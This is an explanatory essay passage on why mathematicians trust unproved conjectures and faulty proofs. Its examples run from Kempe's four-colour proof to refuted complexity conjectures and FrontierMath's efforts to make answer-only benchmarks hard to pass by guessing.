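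Many other results assumed ETH or SETH. For example, finding k people who all know each other in a group of n takes about n^k steps if you check every set of k people, and ETH implied that no method could do fundamentally better as k grows. SETH implied that counting the edits needed to turn one text of length n into another takes about n² steps. Fortnow points out that the refutation doesn't make these conclusions false, but it removes this reason for believing them. The new algorithm doesn't speed up some well-known problems, such as finding the shortest tour of n cities, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

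Two similar beliefs had been refuted earlier in October. One was that checking whether any three of n numbers add up to zero (3SUM) takes about n² steps, and the other was that finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n places (APSP) takes about n³. An Anthropic model found the key idea for methods that take n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps, respectively. Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*, describes the two conjectures as half a century old. For a billion numbers, n^1.9992 is less than 2 percent below n².

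Gasarch estimates that 15 to 20 other problems are equivalent to 3SUM, and about as many to APSP. Each failure to find a faster method for one of these problems added to the evidence that no problem in its group had one. But a faster method for one problem would give a faster method for all its equivalents, so the group did not provide 15 or 20 independent reasons to believe this. Benny's correct multiplications were likewise not independent evidence that he understood multiplication.

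Experts also doubted a conjecture that OpenAI's model later proved. The Unique Games Conjecture says that certain optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz never doubted it, but many of her colleagues did, according to Aaronson. Gasarch had believed all four conjectures and scored himself one for four. He suggested weaker replacements for the three that failed, such as a limit of n^1.5 for 3SUM, "at least until AI gives" something slightly faster.

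### The speed limit for multiplication

The multiplication method children learn takes about n² steps for two n-digit numbers, because it multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. In *Mathematicians still don't know the fastest way to multiply numbers*, Murtagh (2026) writes that people believed for millennia that this was the fastest method, until Anatoly Karatsuba, a 23-year-old student, found a faster one in 1960. To multiply 23 by 41, his method calculates 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, and the answer is 800 + 140 + 3 = 943. This takes three small multiplications instead of four, and for long numbers the savings compound because the method can be used again on each smaller multiplication.

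In 1971 Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two n-digit integers in close to n log n steps, and they conjectured that n log n was the fewest possible. Harvey and van der Hoeven reached n log n in their 2021 paper, *Integer multiplication in time O(n log n)*. This confirmed that n log n steps are enough, but it was still unproved that no method could use fewer.

The belief that multiplication needs about n log n steps had some further support. The 2021 method turns multiplication into a set of Fourier transforms, which split a signal into waves. The standard fast method for computing these transforms, published in 1965, also takes about n log n steps, and nobody had beaten it. In 2019, Peyman Afshani and colleagues showed that multiplication circuits need about n log n components if a leading conjecture about sending data through networks is true.

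On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published a method for multiplying integers that takes about n(log n)^(1 − ε) steps, with ε = 2^(−182). Harvey (2026), in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm*, remarks that, unlike this one, most of the other surprising results released that day "were at least supposed to be true". Because the new method also works for circuits, the result of Afshani and colleagues is now evidence against the network conjecture instead of for the speed limit.

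The saving is a factor of (log n)^ε. Ignoring constants, it doesn't reach 2 until log n is 2^(2^182), so once again no practical test could have revealed it. Harvey still calls it an enormous improvement. The 2007 advance, for example, saved less than a factor of log log n, which any fixed positive power of log n, however small, eventually exceeds.

The simplicity of n log n may have made it easier to believe. Gasarch's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (Computational Complexity, 2026) discusses the habit of treating "pretty" numbers as final. Since 1976, computer scientists had known a fast way to find a tour of cities at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest, provided that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Some thought 1.5 was the limit until a 2020 paper lowered the factor by 1/10^36.

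A guess based on a pretty number is sometimes right, however. In October 2026 OpenAI found a way to multiply two n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, and Gasarch thought 2.25 was pretty enough to be the limit. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) reports that OpenAI proved in November that 2.25 is the limit for methods that use only ordinary arithmetic operations.

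Computing a Fourier transform also turned out to require a minimum number of steps, but a lower one than the 1965 method had suggested. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes a proof from November that the minimum is about n√log n in the standard model, where each step combines two earlier values.

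## How often faulty proofs lead to true theorems

Estimating how often faulty proofs reach true conclusions requires checking a set of proofs that were not chosen for their outcome. George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, came close to doing this when he reviewed papers for *Mathematical Reviews*, which he read carefully enough to find many mistakes. Lamport, a computer scientist, went through all 84 of Bergman's reviews in *Errors in Proofs* (2019). He counted an error wherever a proof or result contained an incorrect statement that the author believed to be correct.

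| | First 51 reviews | Later 33 | All 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with an error | 17 | 11 | 28 |
| Papers with an incorrect result | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Papers with an error but no incorrect result | 9 | 8 | 17 |

A third of the papers Bergman reviewed contained an error, but 17 of those 28 (61 percent) still had correct results, as far as Bergman could tell. Lamport once confused papers that contained an error with papers that had incorrect results. He said in a few talks that about a third of published papers contained incorrect theorems, but the share in Bergman's reviews was 13 percent.

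Of the 73 papers with correct results, 17 had a faulty proof. This false positive rate of 23 percent is within the range that markers found for AI solutions, although a slip in a long paper may matter less than a gap in a short solution.

The 61 percent figure is rough. Even if Bergman's papers were a random sample of published mathematics, with only 28 faulty ones the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 76 percent. In fact, the papers all came from Bergman's own area, and he specialized in ring theory. Lamport sees no reason to expect very different numbers in other fields, but has no data on them.

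The line between an error and a misprint is also subjective, because it depends on what the author believed. Lamport classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, and found 17 errors both times. The second time, he settled a borderline case in the way that matched his old total, so the agreement is slightly weaker evidence that his classifications were consistent.

The false results were also not independent of each other. Two of the eight in the first batch were false because they relied on false results in other papers Bergman had reviewed.

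### Wrong proofs and right results

The writer Gwern Branwen has collected many more cases in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay first published in 2012, and says of them that "although the proofs are usually wrong, the results are usually right". Branwen finds this surprising, because in psychology and sociology a faulty method usually leads to a wrong result. When researchers repeat a flawed experiment more rigorously, the effect often shrinks or reverses.

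Branwen admits that the evidence is anecdotal, and Bergman's reviews don't support "usually wrong", since two-thirds of the papers had no reported error. A more pessimistic estimate in the essay comes from Ralph Boas, who edited *Mathematical Reviews*. According to a 1998 article by Richard Hamming, Boas said that most new results were true but "the corresponding proofs are perhaps half the time plain wrong". Another mathematician cited in the essay put the share of seriously flawed papers at about 1 percent.

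The essay also retells the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota's story about David Hilbert, one of the leading mathematicians of his time. German publishers planning an edition of Hilbert's collected papers found them full of errors, some serious, and hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. In three years she corrected every paper but one without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen later showed that the hypothesis can be neither proved nor disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics, so Hilbert's proof could not have been corrected.

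### Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border have different colours. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879. He knew that every map has a country with at most five neighbours. His plan was to remove that country, colour the rest of the map, and then put the country back and find a colour for it.

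If the country has three neighbours, a colour is always left over. If it has four, they may be coloured red, green, blue and yellow in order around it. In that case, we collect every country that can be reached from the red neighbour by passing only through red and blue countries.

- If this chain doesn't include the blue neighbour, swap red and blue throughout it. The red neighbour turns blue, which leaves red free.
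- If it does include the blue neighbour, it forms a fence between the green and yellow neighbours. A green and yellow chain that starts at the green neighbour therefore can't reach the yellow one. Swapping those two colours along it leaves green free.

This argument is sound. With five neighbours, Kempe sometimes needed two swaps, each with its own fence. In 1890 Percy Heawood found that the two fences can cross, and the first swap may then recolour part of the fence that the second swap needs. He drew a map on which Kempe's method fails. That map can still be coloured with four colours, so it does not disprove the theorem.

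In *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics*, De Toffoli and Fontanari (2023) point out that mathematicians accepted Kempe's proof for eleven years, but nobody defended it once Heawood had shown them the gap. Peter Guthrie Tait published another proof in 1880, and Julius Petersen showed in 1891 that it was also wrong, so for about a decade a true theorem had two published proofs that were both invalid.

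Much of Kempe's method survived. With five colours, a single swap is always enough, and Heawood used this to prove that no map needs more than five. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 by replacing Kempe's few cases with well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which a computer checked using colour swaps like Kempe's.

### The Italian school

Kempe's mistake was easy to confirm once someone had found it. Federigo Enriques and Francesco Severi, by contrast, disagreed about the proofs of one theorem in a series of articles from 1921 to 1949. They belonged to an Italian school of geometers who studied surfaces defined by polynomial equations and relied heavily on intuition.

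The theorem concerns how freely a curve can move within a surface. A first-order approximation gives a list of directions in which the curve might move, and the theorem says a suitable curve can move in all of them. Henri Poincaré had proved this in 1910 with methods from analysis, but Enriques and Severi disputed whether various geometric arguments proved it too. According to the geometer David Mumford, whom De Toffoli and Fontanari quote, nobody had a purely algebraic proof until 1960, and an "endless and depressing controversy" had obscured this fact.

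The theorem is true for the complex numbers but fails in some number systems where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. An algebraic argument that would also work in those systems must therefore contain a mistake, even though its conclusion about the complex numbers is true.

Other results of the Italian school also turned out to be right. Enriques's classification of surfaces, for example, held up when Kunihiko Kodaira and others proved it again by modern methods. But some of Severi's claims were false. In 1946 he gave a limit on the number of nodes, which are sharp points like the tip of a double cone, that a surface of degree n can have:

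n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 − 4.

The formula gives the true maximums for degrees 4 and 5, which are 16 and 31. For degree 6 it gives 52, but Wolf Barth found a surface with 65 in 1996. Severi also claimed in 1934 that finitely many parameters are enough to classify sets of points on a surface in a certain way, but Mumford showed in 1968 that this fails for a large class of surfaces.

### False claims inside a true theorem

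Modern proofs can contain many false statements too. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same, and all finite groups are built from finite simple groups. The classification of finite simple groups lists them all. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Daniel Gorenstein announced in 1983 that it was complete, but one part still had a serious gap. In 2004, Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap with more than 1,200 pages of proof.

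In October 2026 the AI company Axiom Math finished translating the whole proof into Lean. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that most of the problems the translation uncovered were minor, such as misprints, errors in tables and missing conditions, but that 34 were more significant. Bernstein's *Proof errors*, an annotated list of mistakes in published proofs, describes Axiom's findings as counterexamples to more than 30 published claims.

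The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) defines a group G as unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t. Here O(G) is the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of elements, and a normal subgroup is one that can be used to break G into smaller pieces. An involution is an element, other than the identity, that gives the identity when applied twice. C(t) is the set of elements that commute with t, meaning that the order in which you apply them and t makes no difference.

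One example is G = PSL₂(49), a simple group with 58,800 elements. For any involution t in G, C(t) has 48 elements and O(C(t)) has 3 elements. Because G is simple, O(G) contains only the identity. It therefore doesn't contain O(C(t)), so G is unbalanced.

The Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies unbalanced groups, is true, but its 1986 proof relied on an assertion that Axiom found to be false. A Chinese news report, 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), gives PSL₂(49) as the counterexample. Axiom worked with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon on a new result that closed the gap.

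How well this supports Branwen's summary depends on what counts as a result. The classification is true despite the faults in its proof. But the false claims were also published results, and other mathematicians could have relied on any of them, just as two of Bergman's papers relied on earlier false theorems.

Google DeepMind is running a much larger check, in which its AI model Gemini 4 has translated about 28,000 papers in mathematics and computer science into Lean. 新智元's *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026) reports that 1,109 of them, or 4 percent, carry a note that the AI refuted a key result. The 4 percent isn't an error rate, because the AI may have refuted its own mistranslation of a theorem. Google DeepMind warns on the project's website, *Formal Papers*, that people still need to check whether the Lean statements match the originals.

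Some of the refuted results are also easy to repair. One paper on Bayesian learning assumed that a certain function reaches a minimum. The AI gave an example where the function gets ever closer to 0 without reaching it, then added the missing condition and proved the corrected version.

### Why the record may be misleading

Mathematicians usually have examples, analogies or special cases that make a statement plausible before they try to prove it. Suppose that 90 percent of the statements they try to prove are true. Even if their faulty proofs were worthless, about 90 percent of those proofs would still end in a true statement. The 61 percent in Bergman's reviews therefore doesn't show that the faulty proofs contained good reasoning. To show that, someone would have to compare it with the share of true statements among similar claims for which no one had offered a proof.

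Rota passed on a saying that the mathematician Solomon Lefschetz always guessed right, even though there was always something wrong with his proofs. Branwen considers two explanations for this kind of success but doesn't choose between them. Mathematicians may have good heuristics and prefer problems where those heuristics work, or they may reason soundly in their heads and write the reasoning down badly.

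People may also be more likely to remember a faulty proof if its theorem turned out to be true. That is partly why Kempe's proof is famous, while withdrawn results of unknown status are easy to forget. Bernstein lists several such results. Semyon Alesker retracted a 1999 theorem eight years later, writing "We do not know if Theorem A is true", and in 2009 Daniel Biss and Benson Farb declared a theorem they had published in 2005 to be an open problem again. A tally of true and false results leaves these cases out. Bernstein also remarks that in an older and better-known list of faulty proofs, the supposed theorem often turned out to be false, which is nearly the opposite of Branwen's impression.

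The status of a result can change after someone has counted it. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller raised in 1939, says that a polynomial map can be reversed if a certain measure of how it stretches space is never zero. Mathematicians published several faulty proofs of the two-variable case. In 2026 Levent Alpöge found counterexamples for every number of variables above two, but they don't settle the two-variable case.

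On the other hand, lists of known errors may include too few faulty proofs of true theorems, and many more may remain undiscovered in journals. A single counterexample can expose a false theorem, as Abel's series did with Cauchy's claim about continuous functions. In cryptography, attackers have a reason to look for counterexamples. In 2018, researchers found practical attacks on OCB2, a standard encryption method that a 2004 proof had supposedly shown to be secure. But a true theorem has no counterexamples, so someone has to notice the faulty step itself.

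Isaac Newton gave a faulty proof of a correct answer in 1693, when Samuel Pepys asked him which was most likely: at least one six with 6 dice, at least two with 12, or at least three with 18. Newton correctly calculated that the first was. The chances are about 67, 62 and 60 percent. He also argued, more briefly, that the player with 12 dice throws them in two groups of six and needs a six in each, which is harder than getting one six from one group. But that player also wins with two sixes in one group and none in the other. Branwen notes that readers missed the mistake for more than 250 years.

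Loaded dice reveal the flaw in Newton's shorter argument. The argument doesn't depend on how often a six comes up, so it should work for them too. But if each die shows a six a quarter of the time, the chance of at least one six with 6 dice is about 82 percent, which is lower than the chance of at least two with 12 dice, about 84 percent.

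## What separates the heuristics that held from those that failed

True and false claims have both passed long series of checks, so counting successes is a poor way to tell them apart. A better way is to consider how likely each success would have been if the claim were false. The mathematician George Pólya stated this as two rules in 1954. Suppose a claim A implies a consequence B, and B turns out to be true. A becomes much more credible if B was very improbable in itself, but only a little more credible if B was quite probable anyway.

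Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, derives both rules from Bayes' rule. Because A implies B,

P(A | B) = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B | not A) × P(not A)).

This is the earlier formula for sound reasoning given a right answer, with p = 1 and P(B | not A) in place of the guess rate. Someone who is 50 percent sure of A and then learns that B is true should become 67 percent sure of A if P(B | not A) is one half, and 99.9999 percent sure if it is one in a million.

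One of Gowers's examples is Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 4 is the sum of two odd primes. Finding that 10,000,000 is such a sum adds almost no evidence for the conjecture, because primes are common enough that this would almost certainly happen anyway. Counting the ways to write it as such a sum is a harder test. If primes behave randomly apart from the effects of divisibility, there should be about 38,790 ways, and there are 38,807. Gowers thinks that agreement this close, over many even numbers, leaves virtually no doubt.

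### Euler in 1735 and Cauchy in 1821

Euler's solution of the Basel problem passed tests that a wrong formula would almost certainly have failed, such as matching the sum to six decimal places and reproducing Leibniz's series for π. But Cauchy's false theorem about sums of continuous functions was arguably just as well supported in its day. The theorem seemed natural and worked for the series that mathematicians normally used. It was also consistent with astronomers' success in using power series to calculate orbits.

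But Cauchy would probably have found a counterexample if he had tried a range of examples. Fermat had studied the curves y = xⁿ in about 1659, and between 0 and 1 their limit has a jump.

One could object that this reply relies on hindsight. Fermat was calculating areas under the curves, not asking what happens to the functions as n grows. The example looks obvious to people who know which condition Cauchy left out, but he didn't. Still, he didn't need Fermat's work to try powers of x, which are among the simplest functions.

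The excuse that counterexamples are obvious only in hindsight is weaker for those from Joseph Fourier's theory of heat, which used sums of smooth waves to represent functions with jumps. Fourier submitted the theory to the Paris academy in 1807, although his book on it came out only in 1822. Borwein, in *Implications of Experimental Mathematics for the Philosophy of Mathematics*, finds it hard to understand how Cauchy's proof stayed in textbooks for a generation alongside such clear counterexamples.

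Euler's evidence was also better by the standards of his time. Power series would have agreed with Cauchy's general theorem whether or not it was true, so by Pólya's second rule they added little support for it. Euler's decimal places would almost certainly not have matched if his formula for the sine had been wrong.

The comparison is unfair to Cauchy in one respect, because Euler's evidence concerned a single function, while Cauchy's claim covered every convergent series of continuous functions. If Euler had claimed that every function can be factored from its zeros, he would have been as wrong as Cauchy, since exp(x²) has no zeros.

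### Checks in the wrong place

A pattern can pass a demanding test and still break down later. Gowers gives the example of

e^(π√163) = 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…

Anyone who calculated e^(π√163) to only 12 decimal places would see nothing but nines after the decimal point and could reasonably conclude that it is a whole number. It equals 640,320³ + 744 plus corrections that first appear in the 13th decimal place. Euler had some protection against this kind of coincidence when he summed the reciprocals of the squares, because his method also gave correct sums for higher even powers.

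Several of the historical claims passed checks in one range but were applied in another:

| Claim | Where it checked out | Where it was applied | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's product for the sine | Several of the sine's coefficients | The same function | True |
| Physicists' count of curves | Degrees 1 and 2 | Degree 3 | True |
| Ramanujan's formula for primes | x = 50, 300 and 1,000 | Up to 100 million | False |
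| Steiner's multiplication of degrees | Conics through three or more points | Conics touching five others | False |
| Mertens conjecture | First 10,000 values | All n | False |
| Riemann hypothesis | About 12 trillion zeros | All zeros | True (proved in November 2026) |

All three false claims in the table went beyond the range of the checks, but so did two of the true ones. Checks alone can't justify a claim that goes beyond their range, even if it is true. The tables of values supported both the Mertens conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis. The coin-toss model fitted the known totals poorly, but it correctly implied that the Mertens conjecture was false, and it also implied that the Riemann hypothesis was true.

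Checks are also more informative when someone chooses them to try to make the claim fail. In *Is it plausible?*, Mazur (2012) borrows a term from finance and describes mathematicians as "shorting" their own conjectures, or trying to disprove them as well as support them. Borwein makes a similar point using the biologist Peter Medawar's types of experiment, which include demonstrations that only reinforce what people already believe and critical experiments that distinguish between possibilities.

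The best place to look for a counterexample is where the claim is most likely to fail. Odlyzko and te Riele disproved the Mertens conjecture by looking where the strongest waves nearly line up. For the Riemann hypothesis, Odlyzko examined 175 million consecutive zeros far above the range of the complete search, in regions where exceptions seemed more likely, and found none. Gowers reports that Odlyzko remained agnostic because the zeta function settles into its long-run behaviour so slowly that even those zeros might not be typical of higher ones. The computer-checked proof of November 2026 showed that the hypothesis is true, but his caution was reasonable because the Mertens conjecture had been disproved.

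### Arguments that fail together

Several weak arguments can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Suppose six arguments support a claim, and each has a 50 percent chance of being worthless. If they fail independently, the chance that all six are worthless is (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6 percent. But if there is also a 10 percent chance that they share a flaw that makes them all worthless, that chance rises to about 11 percent. Adding more arguments with the same flaw cannot bring it below 10 percent.

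Such a flaw is easy to miss when the arguments look different. An investor may be impressed that an industry is growing, that colleagues recommend it and that talented people are joining it, when the same bubble caused all three. In every row of the table comparing li(x) with the number of primes, li(x) was too large. The rows weren't separate evidence that it always would be, because the squares of primes pushed all of them in the same direction.

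Euler's checks were more independent than this, because each new sum could expose a mistake that the earlier ones would have missed.

### Counting solutions to Fermat's equation

Mazur distinguishes three kinds of plausible reasoning:

- **From consequence:** a claim gains support when its consequences turn out to be true, as in Pólya's rules. The weakness is that the consequences may not be telling ones.
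- **From randomness:** mathematicians take account of every constraint they know and treat the rest as random. The weakness is that they may have missed a constraint.
- **From analogy:** they carry a pattern over from one subject to another, as Euler did when he treated the sine as a polynomial. The weakness is that the two subjects may differ where it matters.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a good test of reasoning from randomness. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers of size around N. The difference aⁿ + bⁿ − cⁿ is then a whole number from a range about Nⁿ wide, so if it behaves randomly, it is zero with a chance of about N^(−n). This gives about N³ × N^(−n) = N^(3 − n) solutions of that size. To estimate the total, add up the results for N = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on:

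| n | Expected solutions at each size, ignoring constants | Predicted total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 8, … | Infinite | Infinite |
| 3 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | Infinite | None |
| 4 | 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | Finite | None |
| 5 | 1, 1/4, 1/16, 1/64, … | Finite | None |

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, do the calculation more carefully and get a 2.8 percent chance of any solution for n = 4, 0.14 percent for n = 5, and 0.005 percent for all higher values of n together. In the 1990s, Andrew Wiles completed the proof that there are no solutions.

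The method fails for n = 3. It predicts infinitely many solutions, including about three with numbers up to a million, but there are none. A search up to a million that found none would not have proved the prediction wrong, because a random process with an average of three successes produces none about 5 percent of the time.

The prediction is wrong because solutions of different sizes are not independent. If a³ + b³ = c³ and a is larger than b, then

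[b(a³ + c³)]³ + [c(a³ − b³)]³ = [a(b³ + c³)]³.

One solution would therefore produce an endless sequence of larger ones. Christiano and colleagues give a similar formula and explain that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. Since there are no small solutions, there are no large ones either.

The counting argument applies almost identically to a³ + b³ = 9c³, but this equation has a small solution, 2³ + 1³ = 9 × 1³. If negative numbers are allowed, the same construction turns this solution into 20³ + (−17)³ = 9 × 7³ and can produce infinitely many more.

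Mazur extends the count to equations of the form xᵃ + yᵇ = zᶜ, where the exponents can differ. Up to a limit X, there are about X^(1/a + 1/b + 1/c) combinations, and each has about a 1/X chance of being a solution. If 1/a + 1/b + 1/c is less than 1, this suggests only finitely many solutions. But with exponents 3, 3 and 4, the sum is less than 1 and there are infinitely many solutions, because 18³ + 9³ = 9⁴ and multiplying every term by k¹² gives another solution for each whole number k.

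Mazur therefore counts only solutions whose three numbers have no common factor. Henri Darmon and Andrew Granville proved in 1995 that, with this restriction, the prediction is correct for every such set of exponents.

### Euler's conjecture about sums of powers

In 1769 Euler conjectured that three fourth powers never add up to a fourth power, that four fifth powers never add up to a fifth power, and so on. He reasoned by analogy with the fact that two cubes never add up to a cube.

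The counting argument gives the opposite answer. In a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ there are four numbers to choose, so there are about N⁴ combinations of size N, each with a chance of about N^(−4) of satisfying the equation. This predicts roughly the same number of solutions at every size, and infinitely many in total. The result is the same for every other case of Euler's conjecture, including four fifth powers and two cubes. For two cubes the prediction is wrong because of the hidden formula, and Euler had generalized from that exception.

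Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted the conjecture for fifth powers in 1966 by finding that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Noam Elkies refuted it for fourth powers in 1988, and Roger Frye then found the smallest counterexample:

95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴.

By 1967, searches had ruled out any such solution with d up to 220,000. This was only weak support for Euler. A rough count gives each value of d about a 0.1/d chance of working, which adds up to about 1.3 expected solutions over the whole range. The search therefore had about a one in four chance of finding nothing even if the random model was right.

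### The presumption of independence

These counting arguments all multiply probabilities as if the events were unrelated. Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence. If you know the probability of each of two events but not how they are related, you multiply to estimate the probability of both, then revise the estimate if you find a connection.

They illustrate this with twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. If x and x + 2 each have about a 1/log N chance of being prime, independently of each other, there should be about N/(log N)² twin prime pairs up to N. The same reasoning gives just as many pairs of primes x and x + 1. But one of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3.

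Divisibility has a much smaller effect on twin primes. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes cancels part of this gain, so the final estimate is about 30 percent higher than the first.

An estimate of this kind can be wrong by chance or because it leaves out a connection. Christiano and colleagues point out that the calculated probability accounts only for chance. That is why the method could assign a probability of 100 percent to cubes having solutions and still be wrong.

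Most corrections are smaller. For fourth powers in Fermat's equation, checking one small case lowers the researchers' estimate from 2.8 to 2.3 percent, and allowing for multiples of smaller solutions lowers it to 1.4 percent. Accounting for how fourth powers are spread out and what remainders they leave on division by 5 then raises it to 2.2 percent.

Mazur describes another correction, which Emil Artin made to his own conjecture. Artin wanted to know the share of primes p for which a given number is a primitive root, meaning that its powers leave every nonzero remainder on division by p. The number can fail to be a primitive root in one way for each prime q, and Artin first treated these failures as independent.

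The number 5 fails at q = 2 for half of all primes p and at q = 5 for one in 20. Every prime in the second group is also in the first, so 5 avoids both failures for half of all primes, or 20/40. Treating the failures as independent would instead give 1/2 × 19/20, or 19/40.

Nobody has turned this kind of reasoning into a reliable procedure. Christiano and colleagues list six properties such a procedure should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring repeated arguments, and in 2022 they knew of no procedure with all six. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also proposes that a good estimator should not be able to predict its own errors.

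The success rate of these arguments is also uncertain. Christiano and colleagues looked at a random sample from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in number theory and estimated that they could find a convincing argument of this type for more than 75 percent of the conjectures. But they warned that, without a formal definition, they could not assess how often people can construct equally convincing arguments for false conclusions.

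### From old cases to new ones

Testing a method doesn't explain why it works. Christiano and colleagues imagine a circuit that outputs 1 on each of 1,000 randomly chosen inputs. Its failure rate on inputs chosen the same way is then probably below 0.3 percent. They consider such a test more convincing than a heuristic argument about the circuit's average output, because the test can't go wrong by overlooking a connection. But it doesn't reveal what makes the circuit output 1, and it would work equally well if someone had scrambled the design so that nobody could understand it.

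Outcome grading tests a solver in the same way. A long record of right answers is good evidence that the solver's method works on similar questions, even if the grader doesn't know the method. That evidence doesn't automatically carry over to larger numbers or other kinds of problems. Likewise, the finding that 61 percent of the faulty papers Bergman reviewed had correct results is about published algebra, not faulty arguments in general.

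A grader needs to know why a method works before trusting it on new cases. The rule that a number above 7 is prime if 2, 3, 5 and 7 don't divide it is correct up to 120, but a grader couldn't tell from that record alone that it fails at 121. The failure is predictable from the reason the rule works. A number that isn't prime must have a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the rule first fails at the square of 11, the first prime missing from the list. The same reasoning shows that adding 11 to the list makes the rule work up to 168.

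The counting argument for Fermat's equation shows how an incomplete explanation can mislead. It explains why the equation should have many solutions for some exponents and few for others, and it is right for n = 2, 4 and 5. A grader who checked only those cases would have had no reason to expect it to fail for n = 3. To find the problem, the grader would have had to question the assumption that the solutions were independent.

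## Making answer-only tests hard to pass by guessing

A question writer can often make a familiar shortcut fail. If the puzzle about joining n points on a circle asks about n = 20 instead of n = 5, the doubling rule gives 524,288 when the answer is 5,036, and a blind guess has almost no chance of being right.

A better-informed guess can still succeed. Suppose a solver assumes, without giving a reason, that the formula is a polynomial of degree four, and fits one to the first five values: 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The result happens to be the true formula, so it gives the correct answer for n = 20, which is 5,036. Outcome-only grading gives this solver the same mark as one who proved the formula.

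### Taking away the options

The simplest precaution is to ask for an exact answer instead of offering a choice. Yeadon and colleagues started with 178 text-only physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and dropped the 34 that didn't ask for an exact answer, to reduce lucky guesses. They also removed questions that only required recalling a fact.

Yet about 16 percent of the right answers the researchers examined had flawed reasoning, since removing the multiple-choice options doesn't prevent mistakes that happen not to change the answer. Grading exact answers also requires a correct key, and 16 of the 99 keys they checked closely were wrong or physically impossible.

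### Guessproof problems

FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, has hundreds of original problems written by mathematicians, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. It has a stricter standard for preventing guessing. In *FrontierMath*, Glazer, Erdil and colleagues (2024) asked for problems to be "guessproof". As a rule of thumb, a solver should have no more than a 1 percent chance of finding the answer without doing most of the work.

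The standard covers informed shortcuts as well as blind guesses, so the circle puzzle would fail it however large n was. But someone has to think of the shortcuts in order to rule them out. One contributor, commenting on a post about the test, reported that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". That contributor had treated guessproofness as a critical constraint, while another, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had written that he hadn't fully internalized it.

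Even a 1 percent guess rate matters on a test so hard that sound solutions are nearly as rare as correct guesses, and it matters more if the model gets several tries at each problem.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can run Python code while it works, and it submits its answer as a short program. It is told to explain its reasoning before answering, but it gets 1 point for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model can therefore earn the point by calculating small cases and extrapolating from them, unless the problem's author has chosen one where this fails.

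### Keeping the problems private

Epoch AI has published only twelve of FrontierMath's problems, so that models can't learn the answers to the others from the internet. However, OpenAI funded the test and has access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, along with their solutions, in the original version of Tier 4, the hardest level.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the 28 problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the 20 it couldn't, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The difference was not statistically significant, and its direction was the opposite of what we would expect if that access had raised the scores of OpenAI's models.

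A private problem can still have a published shortcut. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author didn't know about the preprint. The solution may have been sound, but it shows that an author can overestimate how much work a problem needs if they don't know of a relevant paper.

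Open problems offer better protection because there is no answer to remember, but only until someone publishes a solution. Epoch AI has a collection of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and it can leave out any that were solved before a model's training data ends (*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*).

Private problems also get less scrutiny. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. The models' rankings stayed similar, but all the models' scores rose, so models had probably been losing points for correct work on the faulty problems.

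### Why o3-mini had two scores

In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved more than 32 percent of FrontierMath on the first attempt when it could use Python. Epoch AI tested the model and got 11 percent. Both scores seemed hard to reconcile with the model's poor performance on problems that require a proof.

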